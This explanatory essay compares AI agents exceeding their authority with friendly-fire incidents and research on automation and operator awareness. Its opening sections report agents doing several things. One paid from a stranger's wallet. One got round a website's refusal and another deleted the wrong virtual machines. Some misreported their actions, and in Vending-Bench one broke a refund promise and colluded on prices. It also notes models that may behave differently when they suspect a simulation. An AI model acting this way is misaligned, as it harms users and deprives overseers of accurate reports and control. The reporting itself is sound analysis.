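OpenAI said of the Australian case, "Our models took actions we did not intend." TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

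These cases don't show how often agents exceed their authority. OpenAI chooses cases partly because they reveal something new, so the 19 are not a random sample of its agents' work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a wider catalogue kept by a research group that tests AI systems, has a similar problem. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Anthropic's own safety reports supplied 21 of them, probably more because Anthropic is willing to publish than because of how its models behave. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overstepped and was deceptive, so an owner who relies on the agent's account may miss the problem. METR judged that routine monitoring of the logs could have caught all 44.

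### Agents that run a shop

Most of these cases involved single tasks. An agent that manages a business for months has to interpret the same instruction in hundreds of new situations. Researchers have tested this with vending machines.

Vending-Bench, a simulation that the firm Andon Labs published in 2025, gives an agent $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent e-mails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and collects the cash. Each step is easy, but staying consistent over a very long run is hard. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had some runs that collapsed. In one, the agent wrongly concluded that it had closed the business, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft, and tried to report it to the FBI. The agent was able to send e-mail, and nobody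 had forbidden it to contact the FBI.

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. Staff talked the agent into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models did better and weeks at a loss became rare. One of the more useful changes was requiring the agent to look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price.

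More capable models do not necessarily interpret vague instructions more narrowly. Agents in a later version of Vending-Bench were told to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance after a simulated year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, the highest result at the time. It promised a customer a refund that it deliberately never paid, and in a version with competing machines it coordinated prices with its rivals. A human shopkeeper would understand "whatever it takes" to exclude fraud. Some of the agent's messages referred to a simulation, so it may have treated the exercise as a game, which makes this weaker evidence of how it would run a real shop.

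Vague instructions can also make an agent too timid. Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania inspired by Anthropic's shop, trained a Claude agent to trade with $100,000 of pretend money. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, that it kept drifting towards large, stable companies and he had to push it repeatedly to take the risks he wanted. The newspaper attributes this to the model's training on much conventional financial advice. After the adjustments, the agent gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500 share index, but at one stage it was down as much as 22%. Nesler also gave it about $30 of real money for a betting site and told it to back the most likely winners of sports games, and it eventually lost everything. That instruction was clear but unwise, because a bet is only worthwhile if the odds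 are too generous, which may not be true for the likeliest winner.

### What brokers allow, and who pays

Nesler used a simulated account for most of this, but several American brokers now let agents trade with customers' real money. Finder compared their published terms in 2026 and found that the customer bears the risk of a bad decision in each case, but the technical limits differ considerably.

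| Service | Limits on the agent | Terms on losses |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood Agentic Trading | Separately funded account; a notification for every trade; customer can disconnect at any time | Customer assumes all risk; Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agent |
| Public Agents | Customer approves each agent before it goes live | Customer must judge the strategy and verify the instructions |
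| SoFi, through Composer | Customer sets trading rules first and can test them on past prices | Customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | Separate sub-account; customer sets caps on capital and trade size and chooses the permitted assets | Customer takes full responsibility for trading |
| Webull MCP Server | Agent connects to the main account; the terms describe no separate sub-account | Customer must verify orders and monitor positions; Webull accepts no liability |

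Coinbase's trade-size cap is the closest of these safeguards to the check on the paper order, because it can block a mistaken trade whatever the agent's reason for making it. Robinhood's separate account limits the total loss to what the customer put in. Robinhood also notifies the customer of each trade, which may be too late to stop the first bad one but can help the customer prevent a second. Public has the customer approve the agent's plan before it starts, when the customer can't yet see the situations in which the agent will apply it.

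Robinhood's support staff can also compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. This could show that the agent disobeyed, but under the terms the customer would still bear the loss. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects customers when a brokerage fails, would not pay for an agent's mistaken trade at a solvent firm. In June the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and Finder found no public reply.

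### An old fault or a new one

A security engineer could read most of these cases as ordinary permission errors. Programs have long done damage when their owners gave them more access than they needed, and the standard remedy is "least privilege", or granting each program only the access its task requires. A transfer cap would have stopped Lobstar Wilde. A read-only connection prevents an assistant from spending a customer's savings. In a handful of cases, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files while running with full access to their computers. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as saying that the model mishandled the setting for the user's home folder and made "an honest mistake". Human programmers have written scripts with the same bug, and either way, confining the program to one folder limits the damage.

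This explanation accounts well for how much harm an error can do, but less well for why an agent uses an access right that nobody expected it to use. A conventional program with permission to cancel other departments' orders does so only if somebody has written code for it. When it can't complete a step, it usually stops and reports an error.

When blocked, the agents in OpenAI's cases often looked for another way. In one case, the model couldn't get free test tokens, so it found a stranger's wallet. In another, a website refused a request and the model got round the refusal. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, describes an internal OpenAI test in which somebody asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The instruction was specific, but the model did not find those machines where it looked and deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. Hyrax quotes OpenAI as blaming overeagerness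 and a habit of assuming that actions are allowed unless "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than its predecessor, although still rarely.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into the system's design, its surroundings and errors in its reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. The wallet payment was not clearly a misunderstanding, because the model had raised the question of permission before it paid. Clearer wording might have helped, but the testers could hardly have listed every stranger's wallet the model was not allowed to use.

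The best evidence that excess permission is not the only cause comes from comparing models on the same test. If it were the only cause, changing the model should make little difference. An OpenAI evaluation tests whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products, did so 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

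Astra's perfect score may overstate the improvement. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra frequently considers whether its surroundings are simulated, so it might behave differently in a real system. Suspecting a simulation also does not reliably make an agent careful. The institute noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they exceeded their authority.

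On the permission view, internet access could still be the excess permission in the wallet and government cases. OpenAI's response supports this, since it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. That restriction is reasonable in a laboratory but much harder to apply to an agent whose job is to look up public statistics, because the connection it needs to reach the published figures also lets it reach parts of the site that the owner meant to keep closed.

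## How weapon systems mistake friends for enemies

An air-defence crew usually has much clearer permission than a software agent. It may shoot down only enemy aircraft and missiles. But the crew normally sees a target only as a symbol on a screen, and if the symbol is wrong, the crew can follow its orders exactly and still kill people on its own side. A mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces is called friendly fire, or fratricide in some military reports.

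### From a radar echo to a missile launch

Suppose a friendly jet returning from a raid descends towards an airfield that a missile battery protects. The battery's radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes from the jet. A single echo gives only a position, so a computer joins successive echoes into a track, which adds speed, height and direction. The software then classifies the track by comparing it with how aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles usually move. A jet that descends steeply and fast towards the battery may look a lot like a missile.

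The battery also sends the jet a coded radio query. If the jet's transponder recognises the code, it sends back the correct reply. This system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), can identify only friends. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. An enemy missile doesn't reply, and neither does a friendly jet with a broken transponder or an outdated code. If the fault is in the battery's own equipment, every friendly aircraft in the area can seem silent.

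John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air-defence system for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

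Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system called Safeguard, which the United States built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where there are many more kinds of aircraft and missile that it could confuse. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But they used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. None ended in a shootdown, and the Army left the war very confident in automatic mode.

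### The British Tornado

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. Shooting down aircraft was not their general task, but they were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery shot it down. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives this account in its summary of the US Army Research Laboratory's study of the friendly-fire incidents. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Another battery shot down an American jet later in the invasion, and all three crew members aboard the two jets died.

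The machine contributed to the Tornado's loss by misclassifying the aircraft. The battery crew's role is less clear. Hawley's description is consistent with either an operator approving the shot or the crew letting the battery fire in automatic mode, and in both cases nobody overruled the classification.

Hawley calls the shot "a permissible self-defense engagement" against what the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The rules of engagement let the crew fire at such a missile, and the crew relied on the software to recognise one, so a classification error could make an ally a permitted target under the same rules.

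### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a person to make a second check before any further shot. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. This arrangement gave crews a new way to fire by mistake.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created a radar track where there was no object, and the software reported it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters (the officer in charge of engagements) ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

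The interceptor was a PAC-3, a type that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. With no ballistic missile to find, the seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the jet. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

The system produced the false track, classified it as a missile, launched an interceptor without a further command and steered it into an aircraft. People had designed the standby arrangement, ordered the launchers to be made ready, and not aborted the interceptor in flight. The order was a mode error, an action that would be right in one operating mode but is taken while the machine is in another. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers without firing them.

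An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He has a good case, because the director had given an order that did not sound like permission to fire, and had to realise that the battery had fired before aborting the interceptor.

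Hawley's 2007 report says that the software misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile, but his 2017 essay says that the track was false and the jet was simply in the wrong place. A working IFF reply could have corrected a misclassification but not a false track, because there was no transponder at the false position to answer the query. Comparison with another radar might have exposed a false track, since interference at one site need not appear at another. The 2017 version is more detailed, and it explains how a crew that believed it was firing at a ballistic missile hit a jet.

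The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, counted one more friendly-fire incident involving Patriot in the same war. The crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. The Board mentions no deaths at the battery in its summary and gives no separate explanation of the incident. Misidentification could happen in both directions, so even a battery with perfect control of its own launchers would have been in danger from friendly aircraft.

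### Why nobody corrected the classification

Other parts of the chain should have caught the classification software's mistakes. The Board concluded that one of them, IFF, had "performed very poorly" in Iraq. Military aircraft then used an encrypted version called Mode IV, and its failure was no surprise because it had performed badly in many training exercises. The Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve and support to fix the problem. It did not say in its summary whether the fault lay in the batteries or the aircraft.

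Patriot batteries also couldn't check their tracks against those of the radar aircraft and Navy ships watching the same sky. The Board found that the communication links, and the means of matching one radar's tracks to another's, did not exist, although people tended to assume that all these systems shared their data. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its closest connection, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak.

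The operators were the remaining safeguard, but the Army had trained them to trust the software. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not fully address the problem in software upgrades or cover it in operator training. The organisation's culture instead encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly for crews with so little training.

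Hawley describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have also measured in experiments. But he mainly blames decisions that developers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. The operators did what the Army had taught them. To question the label, an operator would have needed other information, most of which was unavailable because of the poor IFF and missing data links.

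The Army's confidence in Patriot had some basis. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles caused damage. The Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A crew that doubted every label the system gave might have let a missile through. Hawley also accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm operators who insisted on making every decision themselves. The Board objected that the Army had prepared Patriot for such an attack and then used it in a war where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

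### When almost every aircraft is friendly

In about 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each missile. When real threats are this rare, even a very accurate detector gives a high proportion of false alarms.

The public record does not give Patriot's real error rates, so the following ones are purely illustrative. Suppose the software correctly labels 99% of enemy missiles as hostile, and wrongly applies the same label to one friendly sortie in 10,000. Then:

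- correct hostile labels: 9 × 0.99 ≈ 8.9
- false hostile labels: 41,000 × 0.0001 = 4.1
- share of hostile labels that are false: 4.1 ÷ (8.9 + 4.1) ≈ 32%

The software is right about 99.99% of friendly flights, yet nearly one in three of the targets it labels "hostile" is friendly. The second figure matters for the decision to fire, though the operator might well have been taught the first in training.

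The proportion changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Assumed situation | Correct hostile labels | False hostile labels | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.9 | 4.1 | 32% |
| Half as many false labels per sortie | 8.9 | 2.05 | 19% |
| 900 enemy missiles instead of nine | 891 | 4.1 | 0.5% |
| IFF corrects 95% of the false labels | 8.9 | 0.2 | 2% |

With 900 missiles, an operator who trusted every label would almost always be right. The software is the same in both cases, so a crew can't judge from its accuracy alone how far to trust it. The last row shows what the coalition lost when IFF worked badly. But improving the detection of enemy missiles from 99% to 100% would change almost nothing.

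The Army counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which nine were against ballistic missiles and two, or 18%, were friendly fire. This is close to the 19% in the table only because that row also has about nine correct labels and two false ones, so it does not confirm the assumed rates. The Army counted shots, while the calculation counts labels, and there may have been false labels on which nobody fired. With only two incidents, the figure also depends heavily on chance, and one fewer friendly fire incident would have lowered it to 10%.

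Counting errors per sortie is also too simple, because one jet may fly past several batteries, each of which observes it many times. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were two million, two shootdowns would mean one fatal error per million observations, and few weapon tests could run long enough to detect a fault that rare. Errors also tend to cluster, because a jet with a broken transponder cannot reply to any battery it passes.

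The calculation fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. If interference between radars created the track that led to the F/A-18's loss, the number of such tracks would depend on that interference, and some could have appeared even with no aircraft in the sky. The heavy friendly traffic mattered later, because it made a misdirected interceptor more likely to encounter a jet.

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved the specific shot. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft during the campaign. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval, and Hawley says the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Fortunately, no more ballistic missiles came. The Army later added checks to the firing process and taught operators to question the software's classification. In 2017,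 Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### USS Gettysburg

The Board's main remedy was to give operators more control. But aboard USS Gettysburg in December 2024, people decided when to fire and still shot at friendly jets.

The Gettysburg, a US Navy cruiser, was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement was attacking ships with drones and missiles. As air defence commander, the cruiser coordinated the whole strike group's protection. The Navy released its investigation a year later, on 4 December 2025, with names and many conclusions blacked out. The fullest account of it is TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

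The Gettysburg had had little practice with the carrier, having operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The Gettysburg rejoined the group three days before the accident and took no part in planning the air strikes on Yemen for the night of 21 December. Members of the watch team in its combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the ship in combat, did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return.

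According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian military think tank, the Gettysburg had also deployed with known problems in three systems: IFF; Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft exchange positions and other data; and a system that combines radar data from several ships. The investigation found that the IFF display sometimes showed old information or failed to match replies to radar tracks. Link 16 had been getting worse for weeks, and it failed for about three hours on the night of the strikes. Air Force Times reports that this outage ended more than two hours before the shooting, so a complete loss of the link can't be the immediate cause. But the investigation also listed a continuing fault in the Link 16 messages that aircraft use to report their identity and position.

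The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Navy expected. Commanders reassigned some of the returning strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Around the time the jets headed back to the carrier, a new watch was taking over in the combat information centre. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new watch did not know.

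Some radio messages about the returning jets went unacknowledged, and people on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Two F/A-18s still in the air appeared on its screens as "unknown". The watch team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire.

The Gettysburg launched two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first jet, which was serving as a tanker, watched a missile climb and then turn towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers pulled them from the sea. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, switched on their afterburners and came close to ejecting. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. By then somebody had called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer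 on duty, still did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

### Failed automation or a bad decision

The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), treats the accident mainly as a human failure, citing too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" (people willing to challenge a mistaken decision) on the cruiser. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but the same article says the IFF malfunctioned. These statements are compatible only if a software fault doesn't count as mechanical.

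Software was part of the problem. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF fault affected ships "across the board", not just the Gettysburg or other cruisers. Since the accident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that these ships use. If the IFF had worked, the two jets would probably have appeared as friendly, and there would have been no apparent reason to fire on them.

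The screens showed the jets as "unknown", and people concluded that they were missiles, whereas in the Tornado case the software itself produced the hostile label. The investigation found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain, and The Washington Times reported that "multiple data points" indicated friendly aircraft. The captain could also have found out about the equipment faults and compensated for them. If he had warned the new watch that the IFF was unreliable, an unanswered query would have been much less alarming.

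The Gettysburg's crew wrongly believed that every friendly jet had landed, which probably did as much harm as the IFF fault. In the Patriot calculation, there were thousands of friendly flights for each missile, so an operator should be suspicious of a hostile label. But if no friendly aircraft are in the air and the enemy is firing missiles, an unknown object coming towards the ships is very likely to be hostile. The crew's reasoning was sound given their false belief, which the silent IFF seemed to support.

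The evidence therefore better fits people acting on degraded information from their systems than automation acting alone. Repairing the IFF might have prevented the accident, and so might a crew that knew where its own jets were. This is consistent with the investigation's finding that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted that he had not properly assessed the combined risk of faulty equipment and an unpractised strike group.

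The Navy replaced the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. His replacement is weak evidence of how the Navy divided the blame, because he had completed a standard two-year tour and the Navy has not disclosed what disciplinary action it took. Aegis cruisers had misjudged approaching aircraft before, most notoriously in 1988, when USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

The Gettysburg incident is hard to reconcile with the view that a human in the loop prevents friendly fire. A person can correct a machine's error with information the machine lacks. Much of that information was available to the captain, but he had lost track of the situation and his team was unable to help him recover. He had approved the shots himself, so a rule requiring his personal approval for each one would have changed nothing.

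### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States again lost aircraft to friendly fire in its war with Iran, but the public evidence so far shows little about the part automation played. On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake.

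*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. The losses may therefore not belong in Patriot's record, even though "air defences" suggests a missile battery. Air Data News judged the visible damage consistent with a missile arriving from behind, and noted that neither government had confirmed which weapon was involved. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses, which supports that classification but does not explain the cause.

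An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", CBS News reported in *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The pilot ejected and was rescued.

No full investigation of either incident appears to be public. To compare them with the Patriot or Gettysburg shootdowns, investigators would need to establish what the attacking crews saw on their displays, whether the IFF query received a reply, and who or what first identified the jets as hostile. If a pilot fired at the F-15Es from close behind, the pilot may have been able to see them, and a misread radar track would explain the mistake much less well than it does for the Tornado.

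## Why operators misunderstand what automation is doing

The crew of the Gettysburg had faulty equipment and too little practice with the ships around them. But operators also lose track of what automated systems are doing when the systems work as designed. Psychologists have spent decades studying how this happens, mostly in factories and cockpits.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Much of this research starts from an argument about industrial control rooms that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automating the easy parts of the job can make the difficult parts harder.

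Suppose the warehouse manager ordered paper herself for years before the program took over, and knew how much each office used and which deliveries tended to run late. Two years later the program fails in the week before the exams, and she has to work out what is on order and how long the stock will last. She is out of practice, and she only has to do the job again when conditions are abnormal.

Bainbridge described several things that operators lose when they only monitor an automated system, including manual skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may control the plant like a beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or a mistake in his own last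 action.

Operators who monitor automation also lose knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Operators who only monitor also lack a feel for what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

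Bainbridge thought people could not watch for faults well. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a firm installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge whether those decisions are right.

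Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of research on automation, calls much the same problem an "automation conundrum": as a system becomes more reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. She thought training was not enough for failures that develop within seconds, which need an automatic response. If nobody can build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

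### What is it doing now?

The operators in Bainbridge's paper mostly watch their automation, but airline pilots also give it instructions throughout a flight, and misunderstandings often begin with those instructions. In 1997 Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described the results as automation surprises, events in which an automated system does something its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) lists questions that pilots ask when they describe such events, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

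Operators usually notice that they have misunderstood an automated system some time after the misunderstanding begins. For example, a pilot may enter an instruction that leaves the autopilot with different settings from those the pilot believes it has. The displays show the real settings, but crews generally notice the difference only when the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover.

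Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise its users when three conditions coincide: it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Feedback can be weak even when all the data are on display. For example, a cockpit display may show a change only by replacing one abbreviation with another in a small label, and it takes effort for the pilot to notice this and work out what it means for the next few minutes.

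Automation can also hide a problem by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for the loss, so the pilot didn't learn of it until the autopilot reached its limit. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A human co-pilot struggling to hold the aircraft straight would probably have told the pilot sooner.

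### The wrong mode at Strasbourg

Many automated systems have modes, and the same input can mean different things in each, as when the order to ready the Patriot launchers fired one of them. Pilots can make the same kind of mode error. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The crew could set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and display window. Entering 3.3 degrees in the angle mode would have produced a normal descent of roughly 850 feet a minute at approach speed. In the vertical speed mode, "33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, about four times as fast. SA Technologies, a firm that specialises in human awareness of complex systems, presents the crash as a possible case of this mode error, but no surviving evidence proves what the pilots meant to enter.

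A mode error occurs only when a person has lost track of the machine's mode and the machine responds to the same input differently in different modes. Every additional mode gives operators more to learn and, as Sarter and Woods point out in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, more to keep track of while they work. Some systems also change mode by themselves, for instance on reaching a certain altitude, so an aircraft can be in the wrong mode without the pilot having selected it.

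Researchers asked 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle, which controls engine power, switched on. Sixteen described pulling the throttles back and braking. But below 64 knots the autothrottle would have pushed the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnected it, which only four pilots mentioned. Fourteen of the 20 had considerable experience of flying that aircraft on scheduled routes, so they must have included most of those who gave the incomplete answer. Pilots rarely abort a take-off at that speed, and routine flights had given them little reason to discover the gap.

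### How well people detect a failure

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested whether people become less watchful when automation's reliability is constant. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in other equipment. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

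After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using one with variable reliability. This happened even when the constant reliability was low, so learned trust in a good machine can't fully explain it. Participants seem to have stopped checking a routine whose behaviour never changed. When monitoring was their only task, the effect disappeared and people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

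That last result qualifies Bainbridge's pessimism about monitoring, since the participants could watch a machine well for half an hour if they had no other task. But their machine malfunctioned often, whereas she was writing about events that hardly ever occur, and people in real control rooms and cockpits usually have other tasks. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, summarises related experiments in which people found 70% of engine malfunctions when they checked by hand but fewer than 40% when they supervised an automatic check. Pilots did better than the other participants but still found fewer than 60%.

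After operators detect a failure, they still have to recover from it. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions from stored rules. Some participants made the decisions themselves with its advice, while others left everything to it. When the system failed, those who had worked under full automation took longer to make their next decisions and understood their situation less well. These effects were smaller among participants who had kept part of the decision.

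When a person and a machine share a task, it matters which part each does. Kaber and Endsley asked 30 students to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, under ten arrangements from fully manual to fully automatic. In normal running, the students did best when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. Performance was worse when people and the computer both generated strategies. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by the same two researchers, reports that people recovered from failures better when they had been carrying out part of the task themselves. So help with carrying out the task improved normal performance but could leave people less prepared to take over.

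Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that this trade-off was largely general. In Johnson's (2025) summary, higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and reduced operators' work, but worsened their awareness and their recovery from failure. But 18 experiments are not many, and critics doubt that results from fairly simple tasks can predict what happens in a complex plant, where the operators are specialists and faults interact.

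Experiments disagree on whether people detect failures better when they control a system themselves or when they monitor automation. Gawron describes a 1977 experiment by Arye Ephrath and Renwick Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. The pilots were slower to notice a failure in whichever direction they were steering by hand, and they missed some failures there but none in the direction the autopilot controlled. In a series of experiments that began soon afterwards, Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens had participants follow a moving target on a screen. These participants detected failures faster and more accurately when they controlled the system themselves.

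William Rouse suggested in 1981 that manual control helps if the controls give the operator useful cues and leave enough attention to notice them. Landing an aircraft blind takes almost all of a pilot's attention, but following a target on a screen doesn't. This explanation fits both results, although Rouse proposed it after seeing them. Research on partly automated cars is similarly divided. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and that findings are also mixed on whether it changes their mental workload.

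Whether pilots notice a failure, and how quickly they respond, also depends heavily on the kind of failure. In a 1968 study that Gawron reviews, pilots missed 39 of 216 simulated failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it began to drift off course. In a 1997 experiment, 24 pilots responded to a violent roll within about five seconds. They took between 3.6 and 15.8 seconds to respond to a runaway pitch-down, in which the aircraft's nose keeps dropping, and between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to respond to a slow drift in one instrument.

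### The Boeing 737 MAX

Response times of this kind mattered greatly in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which affected its handling when the nose was unusually high. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

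A single MCAS activation lasted up to about ten seconds. The pilot could interrupt and reverse it with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly. The manuals airlines gave their pilots did not explain MCAS.

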